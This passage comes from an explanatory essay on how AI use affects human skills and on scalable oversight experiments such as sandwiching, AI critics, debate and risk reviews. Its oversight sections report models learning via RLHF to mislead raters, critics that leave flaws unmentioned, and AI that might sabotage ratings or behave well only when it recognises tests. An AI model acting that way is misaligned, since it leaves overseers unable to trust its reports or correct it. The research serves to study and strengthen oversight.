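Different instructions may partly explain the conflict with the programming trial. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee. The students knew that their main task was to learn, and they earned lottery tickets for correct test answers. Their material may also have been easier to learn from an explanation, since a clear account of gene editing can teach someone the facts, while finding errors in code takes practice.

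### Asking for explanations or answers

In both experiments, people who asked AI for explanations later did better than people who asked it to do the work. Of the students who used AI, only 9 percent mainly had it write for them. Their first essays got higher ratings than those of students without AI, but the advantage was gone a week later. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, AI users who mainly asked for answers to the fraction problems solved 65 percent by themselves later. Those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people who never had AI.

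Asking AI for an explanation leaves a learner with more to do than asking for a solution. A programmer who asks why her program stops has to connect the reply to her own code, try a change and see whether it works. She can skip those steps if she asks for a corrected program. In Li, Bianchi and colleagues' (2026) *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, people solved board-game puzzles with an AI coach and then similar ones alone. People who thought aloud to the coach tended to play better when they were alone, and people who asked for the solution tended to play worse.

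But people mostly chose how to use the AI, and those who ask for explanations may be better learners already. Liu and colleagues' results provide good evidence of this kind of self-selection. The 37 people who had access to AI but said they never used it solved 89 percent of the final fraction problems, compared with 77 percent for people who never had access. Neither group had used AI, so using it can't explain the difference. The people who ignored the AI were probably more able or more determined to begin with, although a short test beforehand hadn't detected a difference.

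In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) reviews the main experiments and finds that none randomly assigned how much of the thinking people did themselves. Researchers have instead randomized the kind of help the AI offers, as Bastani and colleagues did with about a thousand high-school students. Compared with students who had no AI, those with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48 percent better on math practice but 17 percent worse on a later exam taken without AI. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of solutions did even better in practice and showed no detectable loss on the exam.

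Another way to influence how people use AI is to charge for it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people solved logic puzzles, and some could pay points to have an AI reveal part of the answer. By the end, people without AI had sped up by 1.95 correct placements per minute, compared with 1.66 for those with expensive help and 1.32 for those with cheap help. These differences could easily be due to chance, so they are only weak evidence. The time people spent working on a puzzle before asking for help predicted their improvement better than how often they asked.

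### Months and years of use

The best evidence on experienced professionals comes from patent law. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some of 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms an AI drafting assistant for three months. Access to the assistant raised the quality of their drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90, according to Nordqvist's *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (2026).

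All the lawyers then reviewed and marked up a patent draft without AI. The Signal reports that those who had used the assistant did 0.32 standard deviations better. Lawyers with at least seven years' experience gained 0.45 standard deviations, enough to move an average lawyer ahead of about two-thirds of her peers. Junior lawyers didn't improve on average, but more of them did either well or badly.

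This is some of the best evidence outside games that experts can learn from AI. It doesn't show that the lawyers could still write a patent from scratch as well as before, because the test was reviewing a draft. They had presumably practiced reviewing for three months by correcting what the AI wrote. In contrast, the Polish doctors' AI took over part of the search, the skill that Budzyń and colleagues measured.

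Only 91 of the lawyers completed the trial. A Korean summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), reports that only 24 junior lawyers took the test without AI, seven of them in the comparison group. It also notes that Google supplied the tool and paid for the experiment. The result for juniors is therefore very uncertain. Autor still warns young professionals to "beware of the illusion of competence," as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*.

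Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming practice site from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't observe AI use directly, so the study relied on signs such as solving more problems on the first attempt, which talented programmers also do. After ChatGPT's release, ordinary users with stronger signs of AI use improved about 6 percent less than average. Among people who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI, the link was smaller and could be due to chance. Top programmers may use AI to practice more effectively, or those who let it do their practice may never qualify.

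People clearly can lose skills to automation over many years. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied accountants who had relied on an automated system, which didn't use AI, for more than a decade. When their employer took it away, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to Lenharo. Budzyń and colleagues cite research showing that airline pilots' manual flying skills declined with heavy automation. In both cases, people relied on automation for far longer than in any experiment on AI so far.

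### Which skills are worth keeping

Skill loss isn't always worth preventing. Many surgeons who operate through small incisions do fewer open operations than their teachers did, and patients often recover faster as a result. Bhuta observes that people have lost thousands of small skills to machines and mostly benefited. If an accountant forgets how to calculate depreciation by hand, it hardly matters as long as her software works and she can tell when a figure looks wrong.

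But a surgeon sometimes has to switch to an open operation when something goes wrong, and these cases are likely to be difficult. Bainbridge made the same point about plant operators. They take over when the automatic system can't handle a problem, so they need more skill than usual just when they have had the least practice. A hospital can deal with this by keeping a few surgeons well practiced in open operations, or by having a second machine ready in case the first one fails.

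A backup doesn't help if nobody notices that the tool is wrong. Suppose a group of patients has 100 adenomas. An AI marks 80 of them, and a doctor who accepts all its marks also finds some of the other 20 by herself:

| | Before her skill fades | After it fades |
|---|---|---|
| Share she can find by herself | 70% | 50% |
| Marked by the AI | 80 | 80 |
| Missed by the AI, found by her | 14 | 10 |
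| Total found with AI | 94 | 90 |

This assumes that the growths the AI misses are no harder for her to find than the rest. Even after her skill fades, she finds far more with AI than the 70 she once found without it, so the hospital may see no reason to worry. But of the 20 growths the AI misses, she now overlooks ten instead of six. With a better AI, the total would fall even less, making her decline harder to detect. Van de Sande and colleagues therefore want hospitals to track doctors' results with and without AI separately.

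Checking a task can take different skills from doing it. With Lean, for example, a mathematician has to check a theorem's statement but not every step of its proof. A programmer may no longer need to remember a library's exact commands, since she can look them up. But to check what an AI wrote, she has to be able to read code and find errors in it, and the programmers who used AI in Shen and Tamkin's trial fell furthest behind at finding errors.

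Some skills also matter because people need them to learn others. Liu and colleagues give the example of fractions, which a calculator can handle but students need before they can learn algebra. Professionals may likewise need routine work to learn other skills. According to research that Yao cites, when robotic surgery arrived, the senior surgeon at the controls needed less help from trainees. The usual ways of learning to operate stopped working, and some trainees had to find others.

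Regular practice without AI is the most common proposal for keeping skills, but if AI helps, experts will get worse results while they practice. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7 percent without. At those rates, doing one colonoscopy in ten without AI would lower average detection by 0.8 percentage points. Practicing on simulated cases would avoid that drop, though nobody has shown how much practice a doctor needs.

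Keeping beginners away from AI until they have mastered the basics may not protect their skills either. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* describes a randomized trial in which law students who used AI early in a task did better later, even without it. Midwest Frontier AI notes that the comparison group also got AI, but only to edit their final work. A firm that wants its junior lawyers to be able to check AI's work in ten years could let some of them draft with AI from the start, have others write a first draft alone, and test both groups without AI every year.

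## Can people with AI help oversee AI stronger than themselves?

A person can check a weaker AI's work by finding her own answer and comparing the two. If the AI is stronger than she is, then when they disagree, she is more likely than the AI to be wrong, so she needs another way to find its errors. Scalable oversight methods usually give her an AI helper that points out flaws or argues for one side. In experiments, this help has often improved people's judgments, but it has helped them less in catching the mistakes of an AI that knows more than they do. Hardly any of the experiments tested experts.

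### Answers that only look right

AI companies train language models partly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give answers like those they rated highly. If the raters can't tell a correct answer from one that is convincing but wrong, training rewards both. A commenter on Ajeya Cotra's 2021 essay *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* expects this to produce systems "designed to look good to human supervisors without actually being good." The commenter gives the example of someone who asks for a fusion power generator design but may not know enough to ask the right questions about it, let alone judge it.

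In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on human approval of its answers to reading questions and programming tasks. The training made the model better at convincing people it was right but no better at the tasks, though nobody had told it to mislead anyone. When people had a few minutes to judge whether its answers were correct, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming.

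With more time, people would presumably have accepted fewer wrong answers. But a company that needs ratings for many thousands of answers can't spend an afternoon on each one.

### Sandwiching

Researchers can't directly test how well people oversee an AI that is better than every expert, because nobody could mark the results. Cotra proposed *sandwiching* as a substitute. Researchers choose a task on which an AI knows more than the participants but less than experts. The participants use the AI to answer as well as they can, without help from the experts, who mark the answers at the end. For instance, people who have read only the abstract of a scientific paper could question an AI that has read all of it.

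*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early version of this test. One group answered exam questions on specialized subjects. Another had five minutes to answer each question about a roughly 5,000-word story, too little time to read it. Both groups could chat with an Anthropic model that often made mistakes.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
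|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI alone, with the best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with AI, answers combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or unhurried readers (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with AI showed synergy, scoring about ten points higher than the AI alone. They often asked the AI for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, or reset the chat to see whether the AI would contradict itself. For the stories, they asked for quotations and then looked for them in the text.

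These results come from only eight people. The researchers excluded two others, who scored 84 and 89 percent without AI, because sandwiching requires participants who know less than the AI does. Both did better without AI than the average participant did with it. Excluding them was reasonable for the researchers' purpose, but it means the published results can't show whether AI would have helped these top performers.

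Participants also learned the right answer after each question, so they could find out which ways of questioning the AI worked. Someone overseeing a stronger AI usually wouldn't get that feedback. And the AI made people overconfident. When the four participants' combined answer to an exam question had the maximum confidence of 99 percent, it was right 81 percent of the time.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed the data and suggested a less encouraging explanation for the gains. On the exam questions, participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one round of messages with the AI. They may have answered the questions they knew and copied the AI on the rest. This strategy would score higher than either the person or the AI alone, but only while people know things that the AI doesn't. However, participants may have exchanged more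 messages on harder questions, so the pattern doesn't prove that questioning the AI was useless.

Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which prior knowledge would be little help. Each of 192 people answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. A version of GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly beforehand. Participants knew that the AI was usually right and were given instructions based on the questioning strategies from Bowman's experiment. Their accuracy rose from 55 percent before they talked to the AI to 71 percent afterward, but copying the AI's original answers would have scored 75 percent.

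Of the 192 questions that the AI had got wrong, participants got 72 right. In 20 of those conversations, the AI gave the right answer this time. In 40 others, participants caught the AI contradicting itself or worked out the right answer from its replies. Some laypeople can evidently cross-examine an AI on a subject they don't know. But participants also ended up wrong on roughly 100 questions that the AI had got right, so their questioning lost more right answers than it gained.

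In a second experiment, people researched GPT-4's long answers online. Afterward they were more confident in those answers, even the wrong ones. Giving some of them research guidance written by GPT-4 had no overall benefit.

### AI critics

An overseer may find it easier to judge a specific criticism than to search for flaws unaided. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested this with models that criticized summaries of stories and articles. In one example, a summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game. People who saw the critiques found about 50 percent more flaws, and also 50 percent more of the flaws that human writers had planted to mislead them.

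However, the models seemed to leave some flaws unmentioned. Saunders and colleagues compared how well a model could sort flawed answers from sound ones with how well it could explain the flaws. They found no clear sign that the ability to explain flaws was catching up with the ability to detect them as models got larger. A model may therefore classify an answer as flawed without giving the overseer anything she can check.

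McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested people closer to being experts. OpenAI's contractors, who reported a median of five years' experience with Python, reviewed code written by ChatGPT. Other contractors had inserted subtle bugs into some of it. The reviewers could run the code and look things up, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticize code, caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did.

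In one example, a program was supposed to open files only from a safe folder. It checked whether the file's location began with that folder's name, and CriticGPT pointed out that a user could get around the check with another folder whose name began the same way. A programmer who had overlooked the problem could confirm it in a minute.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer that didn't exist. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they improved on the AI mainly by removing false criticisms and probably didn't catch most of the bugs it missed. Removing false criticisms still helps, because false alarms waste time and can lead someone to break working code.

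These contractors weren't the best reviewers available. Many lacked knowledge of the software libraries involved, and McAleese and colleagues thought some people could surely outperform the models of the time. The experiment is good evidence that AI critics can help working programmers, but it can't show what the critics would add to a leading security expert's judgment.

### Debate

In a debate, two AIs argue for different answers and a person decides who is right. Supporters hope it is harder to defend a lie than to expose one, which would give the honest side an advantage even if both debaters are much cleverer than the judge.

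Michael and colleagues (2023) tested debate mainly with human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The debaters had read a story, while the judges saw only the arguments and the passages the debaters quoted. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 74 percent with a single adviser who argued for the correct answer only half the time.

Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with AIs in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges reached 88 percent accuracy, compared with 60 percent without a debate, and more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts. But with a single AI adviser, according to Recchia and colleagues' summary, judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

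A persuasive AI may therefore do little harm if an equally persuasive one argues against it. Without an opponent, current systems could be very hard for a judge to resist. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. However, these results don't measure how easily AI can get experts to accept false answers in their own field.

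The debate experiments may also have made the judge's job unusually easy. Judges didn't know the story, but they could understand it, and a quotation often settles what happened in a story. A dispute about whether a new drug is safe may depend on statistical reasoning that the judge can't follow, however many passages she reads. *Human-AI Complementarity*, the Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, reviews earlier research and concludes that debate helps only when the debaters have knowledge that the judge lacks. In its own experiment, people could search the web, and seeing AI arguments for opposite verdicts didn't detectably change their accuracy.

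Hearing both sides may help most when the AI is wrong. Half of the participants in Recchia's first experiment saw AI-written arguments for both answers before they questioned the AI. They did no better overall than the other half, but they were more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so the result needs replicating.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) examines how the success rate of oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees grows. The overseers were AI models, not people, and they were tested in four games, including a debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. The study measured ability on a scale like chess ratings, where a player rated 400 points higher wins about ten games in eleven. At a 400-point gap, it estimated that oversight would succeed about 52 percent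 of the time in the debate game and 9 to 14 percent in the others. The rates fell further as the overseen system got stronger.

The games have clear winners and fixed rules, so these percentages don't carry over to a hospital or an AI laboratory. The direction of the results is more likely to carry over, since a method that works across a small gap in ability may not work across a large one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more encouraging about using debate to help a weaker judge score a stronger model's answers, but it tested debate mainly as a way to produce scores for training rather than to help people.

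### Asking people only when the AI is unsure

Another approach is to divide the work by the AI's confidence, as Agarwal and colleagues proposed for X-rays. *Human-AI Complementarity* tested this on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7 percent of them correctly, while the majority verdict of several people was right on 80.6 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right on 71.3 percent and the AI on 60.5 percent.

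Giving people just those 280 sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. Showing them the AI's search results and selected evidence, without its verdict, raised accuracy to 91.3 percent. This is one of the few experiments in which people improved on an AI that was better than they were.

In a later round, the pool of participants had more practice, and individuals without AI scored 82.7 percent, up from 75.1. Sending them the uncertain sentences still helped, but the AI's evidence no longer made them detectably more accurate. Showing them its full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. An AI helper that suits a beginner may therefore be useless or harmful to a more skilled person, so results from laypeople may not apply to experts.

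Combining people and AI worked less well on a wider range of tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested more than 420 people and GPT-5-mini on questions about science, long texts and deception. The AI scored 68.9 percent and people 49.9 percent. The best way of dividing the questions between them scored 69.3 percent, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of questions. The AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were, and on the deception questions it was no better than chance.

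*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found more room for people to contribute. The study collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items chosen for relevance to AI safety, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous or whether a model was lying. People's majority verdicts scored 62.5 percent, and Claude Sonnet scored 65.3 percent. People were right and Claude was wrong on 12.7 percent of the items, so someone who always knew which verdict to trust would have scored 78 percent.

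The researchers then tried two kinds of help. In one, Claude offered up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order. In the other, Gemini split the task into parts and filled in those it was confident about. The table shows how often people's majority verdict was correct, depending on whether the AI was right on its own.

| | AI right, no help | AI right, with help | AI wrong, no help | AI wrong, with help |
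|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers from Claude | 76% | 84% | 37% | 21% |
| Task split up by Gemini | 78% | 89% | 36% | 22% |

AI help made people more accurate where the AI was already right and less accurate where they could have corrected it. The help failed as a tool for oversight because people adopted the AI's errors. Reporting only average accuracy would have hidden this failure with Gemini, whose help raised the average by two points. People also recognized 89.7 percent of the unsafe detailed plans without help, compared with 81.2 percent with Claude's help and 84.9 percent with Gemini's.

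Shi and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the different kinds of help, so differences between the groups may explain part of the pattern. But the pattern matches what Xu and colleagues found in their experiment. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers helped people significantly on questions the AI had got right, but not on those it had got wrong.

None of these studies from 2025 and 2026 used experts as judges. All of the participants, including Recchia's, came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Xu and colleagues note that the results could differ greatly with experts, particularly on questions that require specialized knowledge. Experts might correct more of an AI's errors, though the doctors in the trials with planted errors missed many of them.

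### What an overseer needs

Suppose an AI system makes 100 serious mistakes. A helper points out a share *h* of them, and the overseer recognizes a share *r* of these valid criticisms as valid. With the helper, she then catches 100 × *h* × *r* mistakes, plus any she notices by herself. Here are three invented cases:

| | Helper points out | Overseer recognizes | Mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
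| Good helper, capable overseer | 80% | 90% | 72 |
| Helper with the same blind spots as the system | 40% | 90% | 36 |
| Overseer who can't follow the argument | 80% | 50% | 40 |

The last overseer could catch 80 mistakes by accepting every criticism the helper makes. But she would also reject sound work whenever the helper raised a false alarm, and the helper would in effect be doing the overseeing. As with a doctor who reviews an AI's answers, her contribution depends on whether she can tell good objections from bad ones.

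A person can use an AI critic to oversee a stronger AI only if checking an objection is easier than finding the answer. One of Saunders and colleagues' artificial tasks was to find values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Finding them can be very hard, but a critic can prove an answer wrong by pointing to one condition it breaks, which anyone can confirm in seconds. In mathematics, proof checkers can even certify that an answer is right.

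Many important judgments have no such short check. A biologist can't tell from one line whether an AI's research plan is the best use of five years. Splitting a question into easier parts doesn't always help. Xu and colleagues had an AI break up conversations to help people look for deception. The AI produced questions about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening, and none about whether the speaker was behaving suspiciously. Its help did not improve people's accuracy on those tasks.

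The helper's mistakes also have to differ from the system's. In Shi and colleagues' data, Claude and Gemini tended to fail on the same items more than a person and either model did. Always picking the better of a person's answer and a model's would have been right on 78 to 79 percent of new items, compared with 75 percent for always picking the better of the two models' answers. That is a good reason to keep people involved even when they are no more accurate than another AI, though it may weaken as models improve.

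A helper could also fail to report flaws on purpose. *Human-AI Complementarity* warns that future AI systems might sabotage the rating process, in which case a second copy of the same model would be a poor critic. To estimate *h* for a particular kind of flaw, a company can insert known examples into a system's work, as McAleese's contractors did, and count how many the helper reports. This test is less informative about flaws nobody has thought of, or about a helper that can tell when it is being tested.

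Finally, the overseer has to keep enough knowledge to follow the argument. The fact-checkers who improved with practice are a hopeful sign that checking can build skill. But if overseers rely on the helper, they may lose some of the skill they need, as the Polish colonoscopy doctors may have.

Experts are harder to study as judges than laypeople are, because sandwiching normally relies on experts for the correct answers. Mathematics now offers a way around this. Researchers could give number theorists AI-written proofs in ordinary prose, some with errors, and ask which are sound. Some of the mathematicians would work with an AI critic and others without one, and all would have several weeks to decide. Their answers would later be checked against a formal version of each proof or a confirmed error. This would test whether AI help lets experts catch mistakes they would miss even with plenty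 of time. A good result would apply only to a field where claims are unusually clear.

### Oversight in practice

AI companies already have to judge whether their own models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk of catastrophe from *misalignment*, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. It claims that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. This is hard to check, because a model that recognizes tests might behave well only during them. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment, so one of the reviewers belongs to the model family being assessed.

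In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk as of July had indeed been low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

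The finding that a model can't yet do much harm offers no reassurance about the next, stronger model, which may be able to. Evidence that overseers reliably catch misbehavior would have offered some reassurance about both models.

The reviewers also depended on the company. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto their review, although it removed nothing. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Even so, METR reports in its accompanying study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible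 interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, override their output, stop them and remain aware of automation bias. The Act originally applied these rules to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

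Knowing about automation bias probably won't help much on its own, since a 20-hour course didn't stop the physicians in Pakistan from following wrong advice. Article 14 doesn't require overseers to catch a minimum share of a system's errors, so an employer could appoint someone who knows all about automation bias and still approves nearly every wrong rejection.

The article is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second person gives some protection against one tired or careless overseer, but both may well make the same mistake if they see the system's proposed match before they look at the faces.
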